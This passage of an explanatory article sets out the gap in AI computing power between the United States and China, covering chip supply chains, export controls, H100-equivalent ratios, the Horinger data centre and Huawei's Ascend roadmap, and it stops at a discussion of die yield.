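# The AI Compute Gap Between the United States and China and the Pace of Frontier Model Training

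## What AI chips do and who makes them

The AI compute gap is the difference between the computing power, or "compute", that American and Chinese developers can use to train and run AI models. Most of the world's AI compute comes from chips that American companies design and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, produces. China is building its own chip industry around the telecoms and electronics company Huawei, while American export rules limit which foreign chips, memory and chipmaking machines China can buy. The size of the gap affects how soon Chinese developers can train models as large as the American ones, and so how fast the leading laboratories must move to stay ahead.

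### Training runs and how to count them

A language model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, that start out close to random. The training software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares the model's prediction of the next word with the actual next word, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this with more text, and the whole process is called a training run. Leading models have trained on tens of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) for more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Later stages, in which the model attempts tasks and a grader scores the attempts, also require computation.

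Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, which consists of multiplying two numbers, adding the result to a running total, and repeating. Each step counts as two floating-point operations, or FLOP. Researchers measure a run by its total number of operations because time and cost depend on the equipment. The same run might take 30 days in one data centre and 15 in another, but the operation count hardly changes. Regulators also use this measure. The European Commission sets 10^23 operations as one of its tests for whether a model counts as "general-purpose" under EU law. The largest runs use far more. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources going into AI, found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 operations, in an undated count that is probably now too low.

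Few developers publish an operation count, but outsiders can often work one out from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × rated speed of each chip × utilisation × running time

A chip's rated speed is the peak figure on its specification sheet. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real workload achieves, typically 30–50% for large runs spread over many chips, according to Epoch AI. The rest is lost mostly because the arithmetic units sit idle, waiting for data from memory or other chips.

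Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI reported about 2,500 V100-days, the work one V100, an Nvidia chip of the time, does in 2,500 days. A V100 is rated at 125 trillion operations per second, a day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumed a utilisation of 30%. So the run took 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 operations.

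A run of 10^25 operations is over a thousand times larger. Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit format. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s would finish the run in about 29 days, and at 30% they would take 39 days. With chips half as fast, a developer would need 20,000 of them or twice the time. A developer with slower chips can therefore still do a large run if it has enough of them, can keep them busy and is willing to wait.

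The chips used for training are also needed for inference, which means answering users' requests with a finished model, and for research experiments. A country or company can therefore put much less than its total compute into any one training run.

### Inside an AI chip

Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. Drawing images and multiplying matrices both require many small calculations at once. The industry loosely uses the word "chip" for what is usually a package of several pieces of silicon, called dies.

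The logic die does the arithmetic. Since 2017, units called tensor cores have done most of the AI work in Nvidia's chips. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that each first-generation tensor core multiplied two 4×4 matrices and added a third, which took 64 multiply-and-add steps in a single cycle of the chip's clock. Later generations handle larger matrices. The number of tensor cores that fit on a die depends on its area and on the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology, such as 7 nm or 3 nm. Later nodes pack transistors more densely. A die's area is limited to roughly 850 square millimetres because the machines that print circuits cannot expose a larger pattern at once.

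High-bandwidth memory (HBM) gives the logic die the constant supply of data it needs. HBM consists of stacks of ordinary memory dies placed right beside the logic die. Both sit on an interposer, a thin base, usually of silicon, with thousands of fine copper wires. The short distance and the large number of wires let data move much faster than it could across a circuit board. The interposer also lets designers get around the limit on die size by putting several logic dies side by side. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM.

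Memory on AI chips has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth (the rate at which data moves in and out) took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Faster logic is of limited use if memory can't supply data quickly enough, so a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can hold back a chip industry as badly as a shortage of logic dies.

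Finally, AI chips need links to one another, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips. Engineers connect them in two tiers. The fastest links join a group of chips, called a scale-up domain, so tightly that the group works almost as one machine. In Nvidia's standard Blackwell system, this group is a rack of 72 GPUs. A slower scale-out network then joins these groups into a cluster.

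### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

Chips store each number in a fixed number of bits. FP16, FP8 and FP4 are floating-point formats (a binary version of scientific notation) that use 16, 8 and 4 bits. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise, and four bits can distinguish only 16 values. But it also allows smaller circuits and saves memory, and AI models tolerate a lot of rounding. Halving the bits usually doubles the rated speed. The H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at FP16 and 1,979 trillion at FP8.

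A speed is therefore close to meaningless without its format. Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, runs at about 1,000 trillion operations per second at FP8, half the H100's 1,979 trillion. Its rated speed of 2,000 trillion is close to the H100's figure only because it is measured at FP4. Comparisons over time can have the same problem. "Huang's law", a popular claim about how fast Nvidia's GPUs improve, mixes FP16 speeds with FP4 speeds, and Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that it gives nearly double the rate of progress they find. Some chips can also run faster by skipping zeros in the data, so careful comparisons use "dense" speeds, which exclude this shortcut, and the H100 figures above are dense.

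Analysts convert different kinds of chip into H100-equivalents (H100e) so that they can add them up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, divides a chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. A million of Huawei's Ascend 950s equal about half a million H100e. Huawei's previous flagship, the Ascend 910C, has no native FP8 mode, so Epoch AI compares its FP16 speed with the H100's FP16 speed. The H100 is a convenient unit because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

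H100e is a theoretical measure that ignores memory, links and software, so two chips with the same rating can perform quite differently in a data centre, but it does give a sense of scale. Stanford HAI put the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, with Nvidia's chips supplying over 60%. That total is probably somewhat low. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (April 2026) credited Google with around 5 million H100e, roughly a quarter of the world's stock, which implies about 20 million in all.

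### Two supply chains

No company makes an AI chip by itself. A different company, or a handful of them, dominates each step of the process.

| Step | Leading ecosystem | Lagging ecosystem |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google | Huawei, Cambricon |
| Logic dies | TSMC | SMIC |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | CXMT, XMC |
| Most advanced lithography | ASML's EUV machines | None; factories rely on older DUV machines |

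Nvidia, a California company, designs GPUs and CUDA, the software programmers use to run them, but owns no chip factories. Its recent generations are Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell, and now Rubin. By October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China, according to figures from its chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited by Epoch AI. Google sets the overall architecture of its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), while the chip company Broadcom does the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC. Google trains its own models on TPUs and rents them to outside customers such as Anthropic. Amazon and AMD also design AI chips, in smaller volumes.

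TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by other firms. It makes virtually every leading AI chip, so Stanford HAI calls it a single point of dependency. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Chip factories depend on ASML, a Dutch company that makes lithography machines. These machines use light to project a circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer, and a finer pattern allows denser transistors. Only ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), which print the finest features, and export rules keep those machines out of China. Older machines, which use deep ultraviolet light (DUV), can approach the same fineness only by exposing a layer several times, which makes production slower and more expensive.

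In China, Huawei designs the Ascend chips and CANN, its software counterpart to CUDA. Its strongest domestic rival is Cambricon, a specialist AI chip designer. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*, reported in June that the two were set to dominate the country's AI server market. Baidu, Alibaba and Biren are also expanding production of their own designs. Huawei depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, for logic dies, and SMIC has to use DUV machines. CXMT, the country's largest memory maker, has only recently begun to produce HBM in quantity. Epoch AI assumes in its model that XMC, a smaller manufacturer, makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT.

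The two chains overlap. Analysts who took apart an Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies from TSMC and HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. Nvidia still sells in China, where it held 34% of the market for data-centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 against Huawei's 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

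Export controls are the main reason China needs a second supply chain. These rules, chiefly those of the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, require sellers to get a licence before shipping listed goods to certain countries. For AI, they cover finished chips, HBM, and the tools for making both. The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and extends the licence requirement to chips in data centres that provide significant compute to Chinese companies remotely, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

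Measures of the gap differ, but *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of Epoch AI's research from September, estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, or 880,000 H100-equivalents against 23 million. Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips, and each has on average about a seventh of the rated speed.

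## Ways of measuring the compute gap

The 25-to-1 ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's output is one of many published figures. In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in the Hoover Institution's *Freedom Frequency*, Dan Wang writes that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China. At the high end, one ratio for chip production is about 200 to 1. Most of the spread comes from counting different things, though analysts also disagree about some of the facts. A ratio can compare the chips each country makes in a year, the chips its companies own, the chips on its territory, or the compute its developers use, wherever it is located. It can also compare two laboratories or two data centres.

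### Production and stock

Production is a flow, the compute that a chip industry adds in a year, while the stock is all the compute in place on a given date. Somala and Bye's ratio of 25 to 1 compares production in 2026. According to the Hudson Institute, an earlier estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put that year's production at about 6.89 million B300-equivalents for the United States and 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei, a ratio of between 43 to 1 and 111 to 1. The B300 is a Blackwell chip worth about 2.5 H100e, so these totals are roughly 17 million H100e and 155,000 to 400,000 H100e. Somala and Bye's totals are about a third higher for the United States and two to six times higher for Huawei, so the two estimates differ mostly on how much Huawei can make.

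Production ratios are a poor guide to how much compute Chinese developers have. Nvidia sells its chips worldwide, and Chinese companies have bought large numbers of them as well as Huawei's.

The stock includes those purchases, but most of it is recent. The world's total AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). At that rate, about 70% of the compute in place at the end of a year was added during that year (1 − 1/3.3). The flow of new compute has grown a little more slowly of late, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). At either rate, a change in who gets new chips shows up in the stock within a year or two.

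Because compute stocks grow quickly, the American and Chinese totals in a ratio also need to be from the same date. If both stocks grow 3.3-fold a year, dividing an American total for December by a Chinese total for the previous June inflates the ratio by a factor of 1.8.

### Chips that companies own

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the five American "hyperscalers" that run the largest fleets of data centres, owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Even without counting other American owners, that is about 14 times the Chinese share. Google alone owned nearly five times as much as all Chinese companies combined.

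No public register lists the owners of AI chips, so Epoch AI infers ownership from sales. It first estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mainly from revenue and average prices, and then divides them among customers. Nvidia has said several times that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have published estimates of how that half splits. For 2024, they estimated that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of the revenue and Meta for about 11%.

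Epoch AI then compares the result with the companies' reported spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capital spending even as the company invested heavily in AI. That seemed unlikely, so Epoch AI raised the share to about 13%. Such adjustments are reasonable but involve judgement, and Epoch AI warns that its figures rely heavily on the public part of analysts' research.

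The Chinese figure is easier to estimate in one respect, because Nvidia designed weaker chips for the Chinese market to comply with export controls (the A800, the H800 and later the H20), and reported revenue from them indicates how many went to Chinese customers. Epoch AI adds the A100s that Nvidia sold in China before the controls, along with AMD's sales there. It assigns every Huawei Ascend chip to China because it has found no evidence of significant sales elsewhere.

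The count leaves out compute that Chinese companies rent abroad and has no entry for Cambricon or the other domestic chip designers. It also omits smuggled chips, which Epoch AI estimated in a separate study at about 660,000 H100e through 2025, with a wide range. China's 5% share of the world stock of about 20 million H100e is about 1 million. Adding the smuggled chips would raise that share to about 8% and reduce the ratio of the five hyperscalers' compute to China's from 14:1 to about 9:1.

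### Chips on a country's territory

In October 2026 Epoch AI released a database of AI chip imports that tracks chips to the country where they end up. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China (including the chips China makes itself), a ratio of about 7 to 1.

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, the step that joins logic dies and memory. Most chips must therefore cross a border before anyone can use them, which leaves a customs record. Epoch AI combines these records with data on domestic production. Converting the data to H100 equivalents (H100e) requires some assumptions, because customs entries list the category and value of goods but not their rated speed.

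Customs records can also reveal chips that sales figures miss, because both the exporting and importing countries record each shipment. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A seller's accounts would probably show those servers as Malaysian purchases.

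This may partly explain why China's share is about 10% by location but only 5% by ownership. Foreign companies' data centres in China also count towards the first figure but not the second. The location figure is more recent and China's share has been falling, so the difference in dates probably does not explain the discrepancy. 何 (2026) reported for a Taiwanese news service, in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, that the United States obtained 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026.

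The same report puts China's share at 18% by number of chips but about 10% by performance, so the average chip in China has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. The report attributes this to China's reliance on lower-performance chips and to the export controls.

Many articles still quote compute shares of 75% for the United States and 15% for China. Those figures date from May 2025, when the world had much less compute than it has now, and are only of historical interest.

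### Power instead of speed

Some analysts measure AI capacity in megawatts or gigawatts, because power companies, planning documents and laboratories often give figures in those units. By this measure, China has about 11% of the world's AI capacity, roughly twice its share of company-owned compute.

The difference arises because chips in China do less work per unit of electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, described below, runs about 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts, or about 480 H100e per megawatt. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses about 945 H100e per megawatt for the mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips that a large American customer had at the end of 2025. A country with 5% of the world's rated speed and chips half as efficient as everyone else's would draw between 9% and 10% of the power. That is close to the 11% share of power, so the shares of power and speed are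 compatible. But comparing power understates the gap in usable compute.

Total data-centre power is an even weaker measure, because it includes the machines that run websites, store files and process payments. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2026 and count over 24 gigawatts in China, a ratio of only 2.3 to 1. They built their total for China from more than 1,000 individual facilities, after finding that published estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

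### Compute that developers use

What matters most for training is how much compute a developer can use, and counting chips by owner or location does not measure this. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of their chips. They rent them from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google, which also rent to thousands of other customers.

OpenAI's computing capacity is the easiest of any laboratory's to estimate, because OpenAI has disclosed it in power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and about 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year had the same mix of types as Nvidia's sales, after a short delay for installation. A Hopper chip needs about 1,450 watts and a Blackwell GB200 about 2,090, including its share of the server and network equipment. Dividing the added power by the power needed per chip gives the number of chips, and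 weighting them by their rated speeds gives a total of 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million.

As a check, Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from its spending. OpenAI reportedly spent $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, which at the rental prices of the time would pay for about 1.64 million H100e by the end of the year. This is close to the estimate based on power. The two estimates for the end of 2024 are further apart, at 384,000 H100e from power and 506,000 from spending.

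The evidence on Anthropic is thinner. The main figure, 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI, a competitor, wrote for its investors. It implies between 1.1 and 1.3 million H100e, depending on how many of the chips are Amazon's Trainium2, which does less computation per watt than Nvidia's Blackwell. Anthropic's reported cloud spending suggests a lower total, since it is about 42% of OpenAI's, while in the memo Anthropic's power capacity is about three-quarters of OpenAI's. But a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, had about 470,000 H100e by then, so a total above 1 million is plausible.

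By these estimates, OpenAI alone had more compute at the end of 2025 than the roughly 1 million H100e on record for all Chinese companies combined. Even with the smuggled chips added, China's total would about equal OpenAI's.

Epoch AI's database of users covers five American developers and no Chinese ones. But *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Institute for Progress, December 2026) estimates that the five largest American developers have about 10 times as much compute as the five largest Chinese developers, and that the United States as a whole has about 8 times as much as China. If both estimates are right, the five American developers have a larger share of their country's compute than the five Chinese developers have of theirs.

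Other recent nationwide ratios are similar. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, uses 9 to 1. These ratios are all well below the 14 to 1 ratio based on recorded ownership, so they make more sense as estimates of the compute each side can access by any means.

That total is hard to estimate for China. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two methods. The supply method counts every chip that Chinese companies could have obtained by any means. The demand method estimates how much compute it would take to train and serve the models that Chinese companies are known to offer. It makes sense to use both because they have different weaknesses. A supply count misses unrecorded chips, while a demand estimate depends on guesses about how efficiently the models run.

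China's usable compute can also change quickly, because some of it is rented chips in other countries. If the American rule of November 2026 on remote access works, usable compute will fall while the totals for ownership and location stay the same. *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026) describes reports from that month that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had begun to cut off long conversations and cap daily use for non-paying users to save compute. These reports suggest a real shortage, but they don't indicate how many chips DeepSeek has.

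### The largest single site: Horinger

Developers usually want the chips for training a very large model to be close together, so analysts also compare individual data centres. The most detailed public study of a Chinese data centre is *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), which estimates the site's compute mostly from commercial satellite images. The site is a three-zone Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, where builders began clearing land in October 2023.

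Cottier and Bye first examined the roofs to see how much cooling each building had. Almost all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, and modern AI servers pack in more than ten times as much power as the industry average, so a building full of them needs a great deal of cooling. The campus consists of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but those in the North zone have very few cooling towers, so they concluded that the zone probably holds no powerful AI chips and left it out. That left four apparently complete buildings, two in the West zone and two in the South.

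For these, they identified the type, size and number of the cooling units and estimated how much heat the units could remove. This gave an estimated 286 megawatts of IT power, the power available to servers and network equipment.

Satellite images helped show which buildings were running. In some images, the fans in the cooling towers have coloured "ghosts" around them because they were moving when the satellite took the picture. One image shows what looks like water vapour above a tower. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a building-by-building timeline, also uses the cars parked outside. On this evidence, the first building was running by June 2025, the second by May 2026 and the third by August 2026. For the fourth, a local government announcement mentioned a completion filing in late September. Epoch AI allowed three more months to install the servers, which puts the start in late December.

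The four buildings would draw 286 megawatts if full, but according to reports on the Horinger area, only about 76% of its racks are in use. At that share, the four buildings would draw 216 megawatts, including 170 for the three that are running.

Satellite images cannot show which chips are inside the buildings. Cottier and Bye inferred this from Huawei's sales, assuming that a chip goes into service four months after its sale. The first building would then contain both Ascend 910Cs and older 910Bs, and the later ones only 910Cs. In total, about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs would be running, at about 1,500 watts of IT power per chip.

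A 910C equals about 0.76 H100e, so the site comes to about 81,000 H100e. The 90% interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, as expected for an estimate with this many steps. Cottier and Bye also checked the result against total sales. Huawei had sold about 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, so Horinger would have about 11% of them, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites.

The largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much compute as Horinger. Given the uncertainty about Horinger alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 8 to 1 to about 31 to 1. On these figures, Colossus 2 would have about 1.1 million H100e, compared with about 690,000 for all the 910Cs that Huawei had sold by the end of March.

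Horinger may not be China's largest site. In a broad search, Cottier and Bye found two others that probably match or slightly exceed it: Huawei's data centre at Wuhu and one that the operator VNET runs at Bayin Ulanqab. The ratio between the two countries' largest sites could therefore be a little below 14 to 1.

Horinger will not catch up soon either. The fourth building should bring it to about 104,000 H100e. The only other AI building under construction in August 2026 can reportedly hold 100,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips, and Epoch AI expects it to open in early 2028. At the same 76% occupancy, the campus would then have about 141,000 H100e, or about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

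### How the ratios fit together

Excluding production, the recent ratios range from about 7 to 1 to 14 to 1. Differences in the lower part of that range mean little, because uncertainty about smuggled chips alone could turn 7 to 1 into 9 to 1 or the reverse.

Nearly all the ratios also use only rated speed. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, argues that comparisons of chips for inference should also include memory and the links between chips.

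| What the ratio compares | United States to China | Date | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly production, Nvidia and Huawei | About 25 to 1 | 2026 | How fast is each chip industry adding compute? |
| Compute owned, five US hyperscalers and all Chinese companies | About 14 to 1; about 9 to 1 with smuggled chips | End of 2025 | Which companies control the chips? |
| Compute located in each country | About 7 to 1 | Total since 2022 | Where have the chips ended up? |
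| AI computing measured in power | China has about 11% of the world total | Recent estimate | How much electricity do the chips need? |
| Nationwide compute by any route | About 8 or 9 to 1 | October–December 2026 | How much can each country's developers and users draw on? |
| Five largest developers on each side | About 10 to 1 | December 2026 | How much do the leading laboratories have for research, training and users? |
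| Single sites, Colossus 2 and Horinger | About 14 to 1 | November 2026 | How much compute can one developer gather in one place? |

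## Why Chinese AI chips are slower

Nvidia's AI chips are on average about seven times as fast as Huawei's. The difference starts with manufacturing, because SMIC cannot print transistors as densely as TSMC. Huawei therefore has to make its chips faster in other ways. Its newest AI chip roadmap, from September 2026, runs to 2029 and relies on using more silicon and less precise arithmetic. Stacked layers of logic should reach these chips in 2030.

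### The Ascend 950 against the H100 and B300

Huawei's current flagship chip comes in two versions with the same logic dies but different memory, suited to different stages of inference. In the first stage, prefill, a chip processes the whole prompt at once and does a lot of arithmetic for each byte it reads from memory. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters at every step, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. The Ascend 950PR, for prefill, has 1.6 terabytes per second (TB/s) of memory bandwidth. The 950DT, for decode and training, has 4 TB/s, which makes it the fairer comparison with Nvidia's B300. Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the fourth quarter of 2026.

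Speeds below are in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. The prices are Epoch AI's rough figures.

| | Ascend 950DT | H100 | B300 | B300's advantage over the 950DT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments | Late 2026 | 2022 | 2025 | |
| FP4 speed | 2 PFLOPS | No FP4 mode | 13.5 PFLOPS | 6.75 times |
| FP8 speed | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | About 5 PFLOPS | About 5 times |
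| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 2 times |
| Price | About $20,000 | | About $40,000 | |
| FP4 speed per dollar | 0.10 TFLOPS | | 0.34 TFLOPS | 3.4 times |
| Bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 GB/s | | 0.2 GB/s | None |

The often-quoted gap of about 7 times is for FP4. It is larger than the FP8 gap because Nvidia designed the B300 to be especially fast at FP4. The B300 runs 2.7 times as fast at FP4 as at FP8, while the 950 runs only twice as fast. For decode, the twofold gap in bandwidth is probably a better guide than either the FP4 or the FP8 gap.

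The comparison per dollar is less certain, because Huawei publishes no price for the 950DT and $20,000 is an assumption. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reported in September that Huawei had recently raised the chip's price by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. If $20,000 was the price before the increase, the 950DT now costs $32,000, and the B300 would offer 5.4 times as much FP4 speed and 1.6 times as much bandwidth per dollar. Chinese companies can't buy a B300 directly, so the more relevant comparison for them is between buying a 950DT at that price and renting or smuggling a better chip.

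Part of the speed gap comes from the amount of silicon in each chip. The 950 has two logic dies of about 400 square millimetres each. The B300 has two that are close to the maximum size of roughly 850 square millimetres, so it has about twice the area. The B300 is also about three times as fast per unit of area at FP4, which Epoch AI attributes to denser transistors, tensor-core design, clock speed and power, among other things.

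### What "four years behind" means

Analysts also express the gap in years. They take a Huawei chip, find the earliest Nvidia chip with about the same performance, and count the time between the two shipping dates. Epoch AI compares Huawei's 950, from 2026, with Nvidia's H100, from 2022, and gets a gap of four years.

This slightly favors Huawei, because the 950 reaches the H100's 2 PFLOPS only at FP4. But the H100 has no FP4 mode, so the two chips are about equally fast for a model that works well with 4-bit numbers.

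Epoch AI also compares Huawei's chips with Nvidia's B200, which arrived in late 2024. In Huawei's original roadmap, the first chip to come close to the B200's peak speed was the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, which is again a four-year lag.

The speed ratio between Nvidia's and Huawei's chips can grow even if Huawei stays the same number of years behind, because the ratio jumps when Nvidia releases a chip much faster than its last one. Nvidia's Rubin runs at 35 PFLOPS at FP4, 17.5 times the speed of Huawei's 950. Epoch AI expected the gap to reach this size in 2027.

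### The September 2026 roadmap

Epoch AI's detailed study used a roadmap that Huawei first presented in September 2025. According to Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025*, that roadmap included an Ascend 960 with 4 PFLOPS at FP4 in 2027 and a 970 with 8 PFLOPS in 2028. Huawei replaced it with a faster roadmap on 17 September 2026. The 960 is now two chips, and 董 (2026) reported in *华为全联接大会* that the 960DT will arrive three quarters earlier than planned and the 960PR one quarter earlier. The speeds and bandwidths below come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

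| Chip | Planned launch | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth | In the 2025 roadmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q1 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 9.6 TB/s | Same figures, Q4 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q3 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 8 PFLOPS | 2.4 TB/s | No separate chip |
| Ascend 970 | 2028 | 3.6 PFLOPS | 14 PFLOPS | 14.4 TB/s | 4 PFLOPS at FP8, 8 at FP4 |
| Ascend 980 | 2029 | 7.2 PFLOPS | 28 PFLOPS | 38.4 TB/s | Not listed |

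Several of Epoch AI's FP4 figures are therefore out of date. Epoch AI used 8 PFLOPS for the 970 and assumed 16 for the 980, but Huawei now plans 14 and 28. The 17.5-fold gap in 2027 also shrinks, because Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT and, from the third quarter, a little over 4 times as fast as the 960PR. The 960PR would come close to the B200's speed less than three years after the B200's release, whereas Epoch AI calculated a four-year lag for the 970.

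Much less has changed at FP8. The 960DT is the same chip with an earlier date, and the 970 is now slightly slower, at 3.6 PFLOPS instead of 4.

The lag in years now depends heavily on the measure. At FP4, the 970 would match the B300 about three years late. At FP8, the 960DT would match the H100 more than four years late, and no Ascend would overtake the B300 until the 980 in 2029, also a four-year lag. In memory bandwidth, the 960DT would pass the 8 TB/s of Nvidia's first Blackwell chips little more than two years after they appeared. Somala and Bye, who took the new roadmap into account a week after its announcement, still expect Huawei to be around four years behind until 2030, which fits the FP8 figures better than the FP4 ones.

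All of this assumes that Huawei delivers what it has announced. It has a fair record on dates so far. The 950PR was due in the first quarter of 2026 and was in mass production by then. The specifications are harder to judge, and *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) cautioned that some of the numbers still need to be confirmed by a datasheet. The bandwidth figures look the least certain, because Chinese memory makers are about two generations behind the leaders in HBM. Launch dates also don't show how many chips Huawei can make.

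### Denser transistors and the lithography controls

The most direct way to speed up a chip is to fit more transistors into each square millimetre. SMIC's best process in mass production, called N+3, fits about 113 million. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for Rubin, fits about 224 million. Names such as "7 nm" and "3 nm" no longer match any dimension on the chip, so transistor density is the better comparison.

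The difference comes largely from lithography. The narrowest lines that a machine can print side by side in one exposure have a width of about

k × wavelength / NA

where NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can collect, and k depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25. The best DUV machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an NA of 1.35, so their limit is about 36 nanometres. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Even with the lower NA of ASML's standard EUV machines, 0.33, the limit is about 10 nanometres.

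Factories get below the DUV limit by multipatterning. In the simplest form, the factory prints every second line of a pattern, etches those lines into the wafer, applies a fresh coat of light-sensitive material and prints the lines in between. With four passes, it can fit the lines even closer together. But each pass takes machine time and adds opportunities for defects, and the factory has to align each new set of lines with the previous ones to within a few nanometres. SMIC could keep shrinking its transistors this way, but Epoch AI expects each further step to cost more, take longer and carry more risk.

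Export controls keep SMIC in this position. ASML has never been able to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese factory because the Dutch government has not granted a licence. In 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines. China still has a great deal of older equipment, and it had bought several hundred ASML systems in recent years, according to a 2026 report on HardverFokusz.hu. The controls therefore limit the fineness of SMIC's patterns much more than its ability to make chips at all.

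China is also trying to build its own EUV machine. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips in 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. These machines are very difficult to build. ASML's produce the light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin, and they steer it with extremely precise mirrors in a vacuum because both air and glass absorb it. ASML delivered its first EUV test machines in 2006, and chipmakers only began mass production with EUV around 2019.

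China may need less time, since it knows that the method works and can study ASML's solutions. Still, getting from a first working chip to a factory that makes millions of them takes more time. Epoch AI expects Chinese machines only after 2030, which seems reasonable even if the Shenzhen project meets its target.

Until then, SMIC probably can't get past the equivalent of a 5 nm process. Its next process, N+4, should raise density by about 20%, to 137 million transistors per square millimetre, and Huawei will probably use it for the Ascend 970. TSMC plans to bring a 1.6 nm-class process, A16, into production by 2028 and a 1.4 nm-class one by 2029. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep a lead of about two to one throughout.

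### Larger dies and more of them

A designer who cannot have denser transistors can use more silicon. The first option is a larger die, but large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall at random on the wafer, the share of dies without any, known as the yield, is

Y = exp(−D × A)

where D is the average number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die.

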